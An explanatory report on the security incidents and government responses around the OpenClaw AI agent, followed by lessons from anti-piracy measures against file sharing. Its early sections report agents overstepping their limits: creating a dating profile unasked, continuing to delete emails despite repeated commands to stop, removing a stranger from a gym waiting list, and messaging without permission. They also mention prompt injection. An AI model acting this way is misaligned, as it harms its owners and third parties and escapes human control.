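The theft of OpenClaw files was a much smaller case, involving one computer. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen passwords, found that the computer was infected with an infostealer, a type of malware that copies passwords and other valuable files. The malware took the access token for the agent's gateway, the cryptographic keys for the user's device and the agent's memory files. A thief with the token could control the agent remotely if its port was exposed, but Hudson Rock doesn't report that anyone did this. It also says the malware had no special component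 for OpenClaw and collected the files during a general sweep. The OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, nevertheless describes the malware as having "targeted" OpenClaw.

One OpenClaw agent created a dating profile that its owner hadn't asked for or expected. Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, had told the agent to join Moltbook and other platforms. It created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site for agents acting on behalf of humans, and began screening possible partners. Luo told the news agency AFP that the profile didn't show who he really was, according to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026).

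AFP also found a popular MoltMatch profile with photographs of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. She was shocked and wanted the profile taken down. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, thought a person had probably connected an agent to a fake social media account with Chong's pictures. But the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), another AI-written entry, blames OpenClaw itself for using the photographs.

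Other cases are closer to Luo's. Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent had lost an instruction to ask for approval when it condensed its earlier conversation to save space. Yue had to stop it from the Mac mini it was running on. AI Incident Database's *OpenClaw users* describes another reported case, in which an agent trying to book gym classes found a flaw in the booking system. While testing what it could do, the agent removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't put the person back.

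### Ordinary failures and agent failures

Some of these harms could have happened with ordinary software. The missing database rules that exposed Moltbook could have exposed any website. An infostealer can take files from any program, although an agent's memory may reveal more about its owner than a list of passwords would. Exposed control panels were common long before OpenClaw. In the cases of Luo, Yue and the gym, however, the agent chose an action that its owner had not asked for, which an ordinary program wouldn't have done.

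*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and found 162 that described a concrete security concern. It added 180 security reports from the project's GitHub page and identified 521 instances of weakness in the combined set. About 35% concerned access control, such as weak passwords or overly broad permissions, and 18% concerned sensitive information being exposed to the wrong people. Another 17% involved injection, which includes traditional software flaws and text that tricks a model into following a stranger's instructions.

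The mix looks fairly conventional, but the researchers used a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, which favoured familiar categories. Some reports describe problems much more typical of agents. One user's agent began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another got stuck repeating a task overnight and used about 2 million paid tokens of model input and output in six hours. Akhond and colleagues didn't check whether attackers could exploit each reported weakness, so their totals don't measure harm either.

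The distinction affects which measures can help. OpenClaw's maintainers can make it harder to expose a control panel by accident, but that wouldn't have saved Yue's emails. Moltbook could repair its leak for everyone within hours, but no one could do that for self-hosted copies of OpenClaw.

### What nobody has measured

No public source gives the total losses from OpenClaw incidents. As of late November 2026, the AI Incident Database listed three incidents under "OpenClaw users": Yue's emails, the gym waiting list and malicious skills that reportedly stole passwords. The Moltbook leak, the infostealer theft and the MoltMatch profile were not on the list. The true number of victims is surely higher, since many people never learn how someone stole their password and others don't report the theft.

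Other records exaggerate. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026), also written by AI, says that researchers confirmed attacks leading to data breaches and system takeovers in several countries, but its explanation refers to researchers demonstrating that they could take over a system. SecurityScorecard's report was also more cautious. It treated the links it found between exposed machines and known hacking groups as an intelligence signal, not proof that those groups ran the machines.

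All these figures are harder to judge without knowing how many people actively use OpenClaw. The 63,070 copies exposed on 31 March would be almost a third of the total if 200,000 were running, but only about 3% if 2 million were. Wang and colleagues cite an article about 220,000 exposed copies as evidence that people had deployed over 220,000, as if every copy were exposed.

Many of the best-known figures also come from companies that sell security products or data. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* ends by offering readers detailed reports and custom intelligence feeds. These companies have an obvious reason to publicise the largest count they can defend, and less reason to find out how many of the exposed machines were harmed. Their findings can still be true. Moltbook's owner fixed the hole that Wiz reported, and other companies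 can repeat an internet scan.

Comparisons with other new software are rare. The October Censys data, as summarised by ClawBeat, covered nearly 268,000 exposed systems running 44 AI-related products. OpenClaw accounted for about a fifth of those systems. The automation program n8n accounted for more than twice as many, nearly 114,000, and about two-thirds of those ran versions with critical flaws. In November, researchers found 35,578 apps built with xAI's Grok that anyone could open without signing in, according to The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026). People clearly left other new AI products open to the internet too, but without the total number of installations of each product, nobody can tell whether OpenClaw's users were more careless than others.

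## How did governments respond to OpenClaw, and did it change anything?

Governments began to act on OpenClaw before anyone had good figures on the harm. In one of the first warnings, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced on 5 February 2026 that it had found people running the agent with weak security settings, according to VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*. The Dutch data protection authority issued a warning a week later.

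The Chinese ministry issued its warning 73 days after OpenClaw's release, and the Dutch authority issued its own after 80 days. For its first two months, though, OpenClaw was a hobby project that few officials could have heard of. It took its final name on 30 January, in the middle of its first big surge, and the Chinese warning came six days after that and the Dutch one thirteen.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Type of measure | Whom it reached | Days since release | Days since 30 January |
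|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | China's industry ministry | Advice | Organisations and users | 73 | 6 |
| 12 February | Dutch data protection authority | Advice | Organisations and users | 80 | 13 |
| 25 February | Thailand's computer emergency team | Advice | Organisations and users | 93 | 26 |
| 9 March | Western Australia's security operations centre | Advice to update | System administrators | 105 | 38 |
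| 10 March | China's computer emergency team | Advice | Institutions and individuals | 106 | 39 |
| By 11 March | Chinese authorities, according to unnamed sources | Workplace bans and warnings | Staff of state agencies, state firms and banks | 107 | 40 |
| 22 March | China's computer emergency team and an industry association | Detailed advice | Users, firms, cloud companies and developers | 118 | 51 |
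| 8 May | Three Chinese regulators | National policy on agents | Regulators and industry | 165 | 98 |
| 28 May | Singapore's cybersecurity agency | Advice | Organisations and users | 185 | 118 |
| 25 August | Hong Kong's privacy commissioner | Guidance on agents in general | Organisations | 274 | 207 |

Only the Chinese workplace bans were compulsory, and they applied to people only as employees. None of these measures required someone who ran OpenClaw at home to do anything.

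Even the quick warnings came after many people had found the software. If OpenClaw gained stars steadily after 30 January, at about 6,000 a day, it had about 35% of its late-August total on 5 February and 46% on 12 February. On the same assumption, it had 64% by 2 March, before the Chinese workplace bans, and more than 90% in May, when China published its national policy. Stars are only a rough measure of how much people used the software, especially in China, where cloud companies offered hosted copies.

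### What the first warnings asked for

The Chinese ministry advised organisations to check which of their systems were open to the public internet and to tighten identity checks and access controls, according to Channel Africa's *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent*. The ministry did not ban OpenClaw, and an organisation could follow all of this advice and keep using the agent.

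The Dutch authority was more sceptical of the software itself. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI*, the authority advised people to keep OpenClaw and similar experimental agents off any system with sensitive data, such as passwords, financial records, employee files or identity documents. It also pointed out that running an agent locally does not make it secure, though local control was one of OpenClaw's main attractions.

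Thailand's warning relied heavily on other people's work. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw* (2026) cites the Dutch warning, Hudson Rock's report on stolen files and the case of Summer Yue's emails, and lists a blog post by the security company Malwarebytes as its source. It repeats Microsoft's advice to run agents in an isolated environment, give them as little access as possible and be ready to wipe the machine and replace every password. On 16 March, ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) passed on a Chinese alert. Fewer governments had therefore investigated OpenClaw for themselves than had issued warnings about it.

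Western Australia's notice was narrower. WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a critical weakness in versions before 2026.1.29 that let a malicious website take over an agent without its owner doing anything. OpenClaw's version numbers appear to be dates, so the fix had probably been available for more than five weeks when the notice came out. WASOC had received no reports of attacks on the state government's networks.

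### China's warnings and workplace bans

Chinese agencies took most of their measures within about two weeks in March, while ordinary people were rushing to install the program. On 10 March CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile". According to *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw* (Jiang, 2026), CNCERT noted that all the major Chinese cloud platforms already offered one-click installation. It advised users to strengthen network controls, be strict about where plug-ins came from and install security updates.

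The next day, the industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts", which included using official updates, limiting exposure to the internet and giving the agent only the access it needed, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the central bank issued a separate warning about AI in finance. The Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, published a safety manual for users, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls*.

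In a March risk notice, a state centre for industrial security warned manufacturers that an agent on a factory computer could ignore the operator and send wrong commands to machinery, which might stop a production line or damage equipment. The centre said manufacturers should not, as a rule, give OpenClaw system-level permissions and should never connect it directly to an industrial control network. Though strictly worded, these rules were recommendations, and the notice set no penalty for breaking them.

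CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published the most detailed guide on 22 March, with separate advice for individuals, businesses, cloud companies and developers. According to *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026), they told individuals to install OpenClaw on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment, never on an everyday work computer or with administrator rights, and to keep sensitive personal data out of it. The advice is sound, but an agent without that data cannot do much of the email and calendar work that made people want one, so many users probably ignored at least the advice about personal data.

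The guide's advice to cloud companies could have reached many more people. CNCERT advised them to carry out security assessments and strengthen the basic protection of the servers they rented out. If a company changes the settings in its one-click installer, every new customer gets the safer version without reading a guide. Three Chinese companies hosted about half of the exposed copies that CyberDesserts counted in March, so changing a few installers could have made a large difference.

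The compulsory measures applied only to workplaces. On 11 March, Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026) reported that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had recently received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Several had to report existing installations to their superiors for checks and possible removal. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reported that some employees were also barred from installing it on personal phones that used the company's network. Both reports rely on people who asked for anonymity because the notices were private. It is unclear how many institutions received an outright ban and how many only a warning.

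Several schools also banned OpenClaw, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine*. Some universities instead helped people secure their copies. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a security checklist, explains how to check whether an agent is open to the campus network, set an access token of at least 32 random characters and replace any exposed keys. Another Chinese university's safety notice warns against the paid installers who had appeared on social media, because they could plant malware during setup. According to the notice, the gateway was open by default in older versions of OpenClaw, which may help explain why SecurityScorecard and Censys disagreed about the default.

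### Local subsidies for the same software

On 7 March, a month after the industry ministry's first warning and three days before CNCERT's alert, the Longgang district of Shenzhen proposed to pay people to use OpenClaw. The draft, Longgang District Government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, includes:

- free installation in "lobster service zones", with subsidies for the organisations that run them;
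- up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) for people who contribute important code, publish skills useful to local industries or build applications that connect the agent to robots;
- up to 40% of what a company spends on buying or building an OpenClaw system, with a limit of 2 million yuan a year;
- a subsidy of 30% of the price of a "lobster box", a storage device that comes ready to run the agent.

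Five other districts, in Wuxi, Changshu, Hefei, Hangzhou and Nanjing, published similar drafts within a week. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) puts the largest commitment at 20 million yuan for a single recipient. Wuxi's high-tech zone offered up to 5 million yuan, according to Shenzhen Government Online. The zone especially favored "one-person companies", in which a founder uses agents in place of staff. It offered them up to three years of free office space, and offered first-time entrepreneurs in its OpenClaw community a living subsidy of up to 120,000 yuan (Wuxi Municipal Government, 2026).

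All six packages were drafts, and the sums were upper limits, so they show little about how much money anyone received. But local officials had a clear reason to compete. The central government's "AI Plus" programme, launched in August 2025, set a target of more than 70% adoption for agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027. In March 2026 the premier's annual work report mentioned intelligent agents for the first time, according to Shiv Nadar University's *Raising a Lobster*.

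### What the May opinions require

On 8 May the Cyberspace Administration of China, the National Development and Reform Commission and the industry ministry issued national "implementation opinions" on agents, which set out policy for officials and industry to carry out. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains no starting date, no penalties and no direct duties for private users.

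The opinions sort uses of agents by risk. For sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide which uses to permit and then apply measures such as registration, testing and product recalls. The rules are lighter for everyday entertainment and office work, where companies assess their own compliance and platforms set their own rules. Using OpenClaw to sort emails would fall in the lighter category, while using it to help diagnose hospital patients would probably fall in the stricter one.

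Under another provision, developers are to distinguish between decisions that only the user may take, those that need the user's permission and those that the agent may take alone. The user must always know what the agent is deciding and keep the final say. If Jack Luo's agent had worked this way, it should have asked him before creating a dating profile. But instructing an agent to ask for approval may not be enough, because Yue's agent had such an instruction and lost it.

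Some parts of the opinions, especially product recalls, would be hard to apply to self-hosted software. The regulators also want to explore a registration platform that gives agents digital identities and records who developed them and how they are deployed. If websites and payment services accepted only registered agents, even home users might have to register, but the opinions don't call for such a restriction. They do call for stronger security management of model access, API calls and extension tools, outside services that many self-hosted agents still depend on.

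Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the same document promotes agents for 19 kinds of use, from scientific research to public services. The document also encourages Chinese companies and universities to join open-source agent projects. Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way".

### A coordinated response or contradictory signals?

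Observers disagree about whether China's warnings and subsidies were part of one plan. The Council on Foreign Relations counts a "coordinated regulatory apparatus" among the country's advantages in deploying AI. In its account, security agencies first issued advice, industry groups adapted it for finance and manufacturing, a state research academy started work on standards, and the May opinions then raised the subject to the national level. Cheng describes the arrangement as a "local sprint" within a "central boundary". Domino Theory sees a deliberate attempt to keep rules flexible while officials balance innovation against security.

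The measures give this view some support. Most of the security advice was about how to run OpenClaw, so a district could pay for installations and still follow it. Banks and ministries hold data that a one-person company usually doesn't, which is a good reason to treat them differently. Wuxi's draft even included compliance measures.

Others see more friction. Wain-Williams, writing for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, describes tensions between Beijing's industrial ambitions and how local governments carry them out. The consultancy Trivium China titled its 12 March report *Beijing throws cold water on the OpenClaw frenzy* (2026). Longgang's draft also offered awards for using OpenClaw in "smart government", only days before reports that central authorities wanted it off government computers. Service zones offered to install OpenClaw free on residents' laptops, while CNCERT advised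 never putting it on an everyday work computer.

The timing suggests that officials were improvising. CNCERT published its detailed safety guide 15 days after Longgang's draft offer of free installation, whereas a centrally planned response would probably have started with the guide. Still, Beijing combined adoption and safety in a national policy within nine weeks of that draft, which is quick for a government.

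### Measures elsewhere and the question of enforcement

The Dutch government took longer to say what it would do beyond the data authority's warning. On 29 April State Secretary Aerdts (2026) answered questions from members of parliament about what further safeguards were needed and whether the government could still change course. Aerdts urged people to be very restrained with experimental agents such as OpenClaw and repeated the advice to keep them away from private or confidential data. The answers contained no new binding measure on OpenClaw and otherwise relied on existing European law and on frameworks, due later that year, for the government's own use of AI. Aerdts also noted that a 2025 survey of Dutch public bodies had found no sign of frequent agent use, so a workplace ban like China's may have seemed less urgent.

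Singapore's advice came later and was more favourable to the technology. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) acknowledges productivity benefits and refers readers to another agency's case study on deploying OpenClaw responsibly. The lawyer Barbara Li reports that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner first made practical suggestions, such as using the latest official version and installing plug-ins with caution. In August the commissioner issued guidance on all agents that handle personal data. Reed Smith's *Hong Kong's new Guidance on protecting personal data privacy in agentic AI* describes this as a marked rise in what the regulator expects of organisations.

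Some governments had considered agents before OpenClaw became famous. According to the law firm Freshfields, New South Wales published non-binding guidance for its public sector in October 2025, the month before Steinberger's first commit. The guidance calls for continuous monitoring, limits on each agent's authority and a named person accountable for each agent. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office published a report in January 2026 on the problems agents pose for accountability and privacy. Such guidance suits an organisation that decides to deploy an agent, but it is much less useful when an employee installs one without telling anybody.

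In the United States, the Council on Foreign Relations wanted legislators to fill a gap in regulation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead work on evaluation standards. The Council was less worried that OpenClaw would spread too fast than that Americans would distrust agents too much to use them. Regulators who share that priority may be reluctant to restrict such software even when they have the power to do so.

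Enforcement is the biggest gap in what governments have announced. Under EU data protection law, the Dutch authority can carry out surprise inspections, impose fines and order an organisation to stop processing data. Infosecurity Magazine lists these powers but names no case in which the authority used them over OpenClaw, and neither do Aerdts's answers. A regulator would first have to find an organisation running the agent, and the magazine reports that some companies don't know whether their own staff have installed it.

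### Did the warnings work?

OpenClaw kept spreading after the warnings. Its star count roughly doubled between mid-February and late August. In March, at least four weeks after the Chinese ministry's first warning, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have OpenClaw installed on their laptops, according to Fortune (2026). One Beijing programmer's installation business took 7,000 orders within weeks and grew to more than 100 employees, the Council on Foreign Relations reports. By 19 April the project claimed more than three million users, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026), though nobody outside the project can check that figure.

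The software might have spread even faster without the warnings, so this doesn't prove that they failed. Daily growth in stars did fall from about 4% in the first half of February to 1.5% in the second half, just after the Dutch warning, but that would probably have happened anyway because percentage growth usually slows as a product gets bigger.

A fair test of the warning needs a comparison with people who did not receive one. A researcher could, for example, use the same method to count exposed copies before and after 12 February, both in the Netherlands and in a similar country whose regulator had said nothing. If the two counts had been growing at the same pace, and the Dutch count then doubled while the other tripled, the warning might explain the difference. Even then, people in the second country could have read about the Dutch warning in the news. No one has published such a comparison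 for OpenClaw.

SecurityScorecard counted 85,000 active copies of OpenClaw in China and 48,900 in the United States in mid-March, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The early warnings had not kept OpenClaw rare in China, but a count from one date can't show whether they slowed its growth. Even a series of counts couldn't separate the effect of the warnings from that of free installation, because China's districts and cloud companies were promoting the agent in the same weeks.

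Most of these warnings asked people to use OpenClaw more safely, so total use is also the wrong measure of their effect. It would be more useful to know how many owners installed updates, set a strong token or blocked internet access to the gateway. CyberDesserts credited public warnings and patches with halving exposure by the end of March, but it compared two counts made with different methods.

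Some people do seem to have reacted. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports that sellers on Chinese resale sites began offering to uninstall the program for a fee. This suggests that some people wanted it removed, but it's unclear how many, and some may have wanted it gone because they found it too expensive or disappointing.

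The workplace bans probably had a stronger effect on the people they covered, because an employer can inspect its own computers and discipline staff. Their effect on total use would still be small. Suppose that 10% of Chinese use took place on the computers covered, that institutions accounting for 90% of that use enforced the ban, and that 20% of the blocked use moved to personal machines. The bans would then stop about 7% of Chinese use (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.072). They could prevent a larger share of the serious harm, since those computers hold bank and government records, unless staff took work files home and gave them to agents they were still free to use. The internal reports of existing installations would show how many copies the institutions found and removed, but the authorities have not published them.

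## What reduced illegal file sharing, and what did not?

It is too early to know what the warnings about OpenClaw achieved, but the fight against illegal file sharing has lasted more than twenty-five years. In the early 2000s, tens of millions of people installed free programs that let them copy music and films from one another's computers, mostly without the copyright owners' permission. Record companies and film studios sued the makers of the software, then its users, then internet providers. Governments passed new laws and closed websites. Economists studied the effects of several of these measures by comparing places they affected with places they did not.

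### How file sharing lost its centre

Napster, launched in 1999, was the first of these programs to become hugely popular. The songs stayed on users' computers, but the company kept an index of them. When someone logged in, the program sent the names of the music files in a chosen folder to one of Napster's roughly 150 servers, as a trial court explained in *DMCA Ruling*. When another user searched for a song or artist, a Napster server checked the index and supplied the internet address of a computer that had the file. That user's computer then copied the file directly from the other one. Users could hardly find one another without the index, so a court could stop the whole system by acting against one company.

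Gnutella worked without a company index. A user's program sent its search request to the computers connected to it, which passed it on to others, and the results came back the same way. FastTrack, the technology behind Kazaa and Grokster, turned some users' computers into "supernodes" that kept temporary lists of the files on other machines. The companies that distributed the software still did not control these lists, because they were on users' computers.

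BitTorrent, released in 2001, made it practical to share large files such as films. It splits a file into pieces, and people send each other the pieces they have while still downloading the rest. At first they found each other through a tracker, a server that lists who has the file, but later versions could work without one. The protocol, the set of rules the programs use to communicate, is open, so anyone can write a compatible program. The digital-rights group EFF (2008), which opposed the industry's lawsuits, observed that networks built on open protocols and open-source software no longer depended on any one software company.

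BitTorrent made file sharing partly centralised again. Most people found films through websites such as The Pirate Bay, which listed links to them, and courts could act against those sites.

| System | How users found a file | What a court could act against | What could keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | The company's index | The index | Copies people had already made |
| FastTrack | Lists on some users' computers | Firms that owned, licensed or distributed the software | Programs already installed |
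| Gnutella | Requests passed between users | Firms that distributed the software | The open protocol and any compatible program |
| BitTorrent | Websites with links | Websites and their operators | The open protocol, its programs and other websites |

### What the courts decided about the software

In *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, upheld most of a preliminary order against Napster. It found that the record companies would probably win on two grounds. One was contributory liability, because Napster knew that particular files infringed copyright, could block the people supplying them and had failed to remove them. The record industry had told it about more than 12,000 such files. The other was vicarious liability, which applies when a business profits from infringement that it has the right and ability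 to stop. Napster could search its own index and close accounts, and free music attracted the users its future income depended on.

The judges narrowed the order against Napster without holding that file-sharing software was illegal in itself. Napster could be contributorily liable only if it knew of specific infringing files, and vicariously liable if it failed to police its own index. It could meet those demands only because it had an index, so anyone designing the next program had a legal reason not to keep one.

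Napster shut down its free service in July 2001, and its rivals were ready to take its users. StreamCast, which distributed the program Morpheus, had written in an internal email that it would be "positioned to capture the flood of their 32 million users". Seltzer notes in *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability* that programmers quickly built decentralised programs for the same people.

The film studios and record companies then sued Grokster and StreamCast. Two lower courts ruled for the defendants, partly because they had no central server and so did not know about specific infringements when they could have acted. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), holding that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that follows, even if the device also has lawful uses. Under this rule, known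 as inducement, the plaintiff must show a clear statement of that purpose or other active steps to encourage infringement.

The judges had plenty of evidence against the two companies. Both had courted former Napster users and helped people who asked how to play copyrighted films. Neither had tried to build a filter, and both sold advertising, so their income grew with use. A statistician working for the studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on FastTrack were copyrighted. The judges nevertheless kept the rule from the 1984 case over Sony's Betamax video recorder, under which a company is not liable merely for selling a product with substantial lawful uses, even if it knows some buyers will misuse it.

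StreamCast lost when the case returned to the trial court. Other companies, including the owners of Kazaa, iMesh and BearShare, agreed to filter infringing material. But people had already downloaded well over 100 million copies of the Grokster and StreamCast software, and the ruling did not remove those copies. In 2008 EFF put peer-to-peer traffic, some of it lawful, at 45% of all internet traffic. The lawsuits clearly did more to remove companies than to stop file sharing. Still, the EFF paper's conclusion that "suing the technology hasn't worked" is a little too strong, because no one knows how much people would have shared if companies had remained free to advertise these programs.

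### Suing the people who shared

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) announced in June 2003 that it would prepare lawsuits against individual users, and filed the first in September. A survey of 40,000 people online found that the number of music files shared had already fallen 23%, from 852 million in April to 655 million in June, according to CNN Money (2003). The threat may have deterred people, but many students also lose their fast university connections in early summer.

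After the recording industry began suing file sharers, the share of online Americans who said they downloaded music fell by half, and a fifth of those who continued said they did so less often because of the suits (Pew Charitable Trusts, *The Impact of Recording Industry Suits Against Music File Swappers*, 2004). Some people had probably only become less willing to admit downloading. Apple also opened its iTunes music store to Windows users in October 2003, so the suits were not the only change that autumn.

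A better method is to watch what people do. Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of legal threats on online music sharing activity*, tracked 2,056 Kazaa users during 2003 and 2004, chosen from a pool of 6,000 very active users with an even spread of musical genres. People shared fewer files after the legal threats, and heavy sharers reacted differently from light ones. Yet a wide selection of music remained available. If 1,000 people share a song and 90% of them stop, a newcomer can still download it from any of the 100 who remain.

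*Lesson Spurned* found that the RIAA's lawsuits reduced music downloading but barely changed how many people used file-sharing networks, because users knew that the RIAA was suing only over music. Even the effect on music downloading had been fading since 2003.

The low risk of a lawsuit probably contributed to this. The industry had filed more than 30,000 suits in five years, or about 6,000 a year (Gain, 2008, *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation*). According to the survey in CNN Money, 10.4 million households acquired music files in June 2003. If that number had stayed the same and each suit named a different household, roughly one in 1,700 of these households would have faced a suit in a given year. In December 2008, the RIAA announced that it would stop suing large numbers of individuals.

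### Sweden and France change the risk

A cleaner test came in Sweden on 1 April 2009, when a new law began to require internet providers to identify suspected file sharers to copyright owners. Daily internet traffic promptly dropped by more than 40%, according to figures from Netnod, an internet exchange operator, that Nordstrom reported in *Sweden* (2009). The Local's *Anti-piracy law has little effect on internet use* (2010) put the first day's fall at 30%.

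A drop that size in one country could still have other causes. Economists therefore often make the kind of comparison that a fair test of the Dutch warning about OpenClaw would need. They call it difference-in-differences, as *Understanding Media Markets in the Digital Age* explains, and call the unaffected people or places the control group:

**effect = change where the law applied − change where it did not**

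If traffic had fallen by 6% in Sweden while growing by 10% in its neighbours, the estimated effect of the law would be a drop of 16 percentage points, because the method assumes that Swedish traffic would otherwise have grown by 10% too. The method fails if something else changed traffic only in Sweden at the same time.

Using Norway and Finland as the control group, Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, estimated that Sweden's anti-piracy law cut internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% during its first six months. Both effects then almost completely disappeared, which they attribute to weak enforcement. Copyright owners had brought only a handful of cases in the first year, and people had time to notice that they were not being pursued.

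The study's exact figures are less certain because total traffic includes plenty of lawful activity, so it is only a rough measure of piracy. A Swedish court's conviction of the four men behind The Pirate Bay, in the same month that the law took effect, may also have scared people. Comparing Sweden with Norway and Finland cannot separate the effects of the conviction and the law. Still, the reversal is hard to explain unless people had become less afraid.

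*Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang, 2010), an earlier version of the research, broke down the sales by type. Purchases of physical music rose by 27% and digital music by 48%, but cinema tickets and DVDs showed no significant change. People who stopped downloading songs often bought them instead, but this was apparently not the case for films.

Under France's HADOPI law, a public agency sent warnings to people whose internet connections had been used to share copyrighted files, and repeated offences could lead to penalties. In *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014) compared the four major record companies' iTunes sales in France with sales in other European countries. They concluded that growing public awareness of the law had raised French sales by 22–25%.

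Danaher and colleagues also found that sales rose more in genres that people had often pirated (30%) than in those they had seldom pirated (7%). A general rise in the popularity of iTunes in France would probably have lifted both by similar amounts, so the difference strengthens the case that the law increased sales.

The French result looks more encouraging than the Swedish one, but the two studies measured different things. The French study counted purchases from one online shop and did not measure file sharing directly, while the Swedish study used traffic as well as sales. France also had an agency to keep sending warnings, whereas Sweden relied on copyright owners to bring cases.

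### Closing one source or many

Police and prosecutors also closed websites, and in these cases researchers could follow the users to the next site. In January 2012 the US authorities shut down Megaupload, a service on which people stored and shared huge numbers of films. In *Gone in 60 Seconds* (2014), Brett Danaher and Michael Smith found that digital film revenue grew more after the closure in countries where Megaupload had been more popular. They estimated that the closure raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5–8.5% over about 18 weeks.

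The closure of kino.to, a German site for watching pirated films, had a weaker result. Luis Aguiar, Jörg Claussen and Christian Peukert examined German internet users' browsing records from before and after police closed the site in June 2011. In the next four weeks, users of kino.to cut their visits to pirate film sites by about 30%, but their use of licensed sites rose by only about 2.5%. *Catch Me If You Can* (2018), a later version of the study, describes the fall in piracy as short-lived. Other sites soon took over, and the market became more fragmented, which would make the next closure harder.

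Both results can be right. Danaher and Smith measured film revenue, so their study does not show how much piracy remained. Megaupload's closure also frightened its competitors. Within days, a similar service called FileSonic stopped letting people share files, so users lost more than one source. In 2011 Germans had few convenient legal services, since Netflix did not launch there until 2014.

Website blocking in Britain provided a more direct test of whether the number of sources affects illegal file sharing. Courts there can order internet providers to block a website without finding the providers at fault. Danaher, Jonathan Hersh, Smith and Rahul Telang studied three rounds of blocking in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020). They used individual browsing records to compare people who had visited the blocked sites often with people who had not.

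In 2012 internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay. Its users moved to other pirate sites or to services that get around blocks, and they did not use legal sites more. Providers blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014, and people pirated less after both rounds. The 2014 blocks also raised affected users' visits to legal subscription services by 7–12%. *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016) estimated that the 2014 blocks reduced total piracy among affected users by 22%.

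The number of sites blocked matters because it changes how many people switch to another site. In a hypothetical case, five similar sites each have a fifth of all use. If providers block one and 90% of its use moves to the other four, the block stops 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of total use. If they block four and the remaining site is slow or hard to find, perhaps only 60% of the blocked use moves. The blocks then stop 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of total use, sixteen times as much as blocking one site.

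Those numbers are invented, and the British evidence also has limits. The 2012 block came before the others, when legal services were less developed, so the rounds differed in more than the number of sites blocked. People could also learn to get around a block over time, much as Swedes learned to ignore their new law.

### What US internet providers no longer have to fear

American copyright owners tried to hold internet providers liable for their subscribers' file sharing. The US Supreme Court decided the main case, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, on 25 March 2026. Cox provides internet access to about 6 million subscribers. MarkMonitor, a company working for Sony and other music companies, detected people sharing songs, traced them to IP addresses, and sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years.

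Cox warned subscribers and sometimes suspended their service until they responded. After 13 notices, it could close the account. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified. Even if that figure is right, subscribers who switched to a form of piracy that MarkMonitor could not detect would have been counted as having stopped.

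A jury awarded Sony and the other companies $1 billion, but all nine justices agreed to overturn the finding of contributory liability behind the award. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Intent can be shown only if the provider induced the infringement, as in *Grokster*, or offered a service tailored to infringement, with no substantial lawful use. It is not enough that the provider kept serving particular subscribers it knew were infringing.

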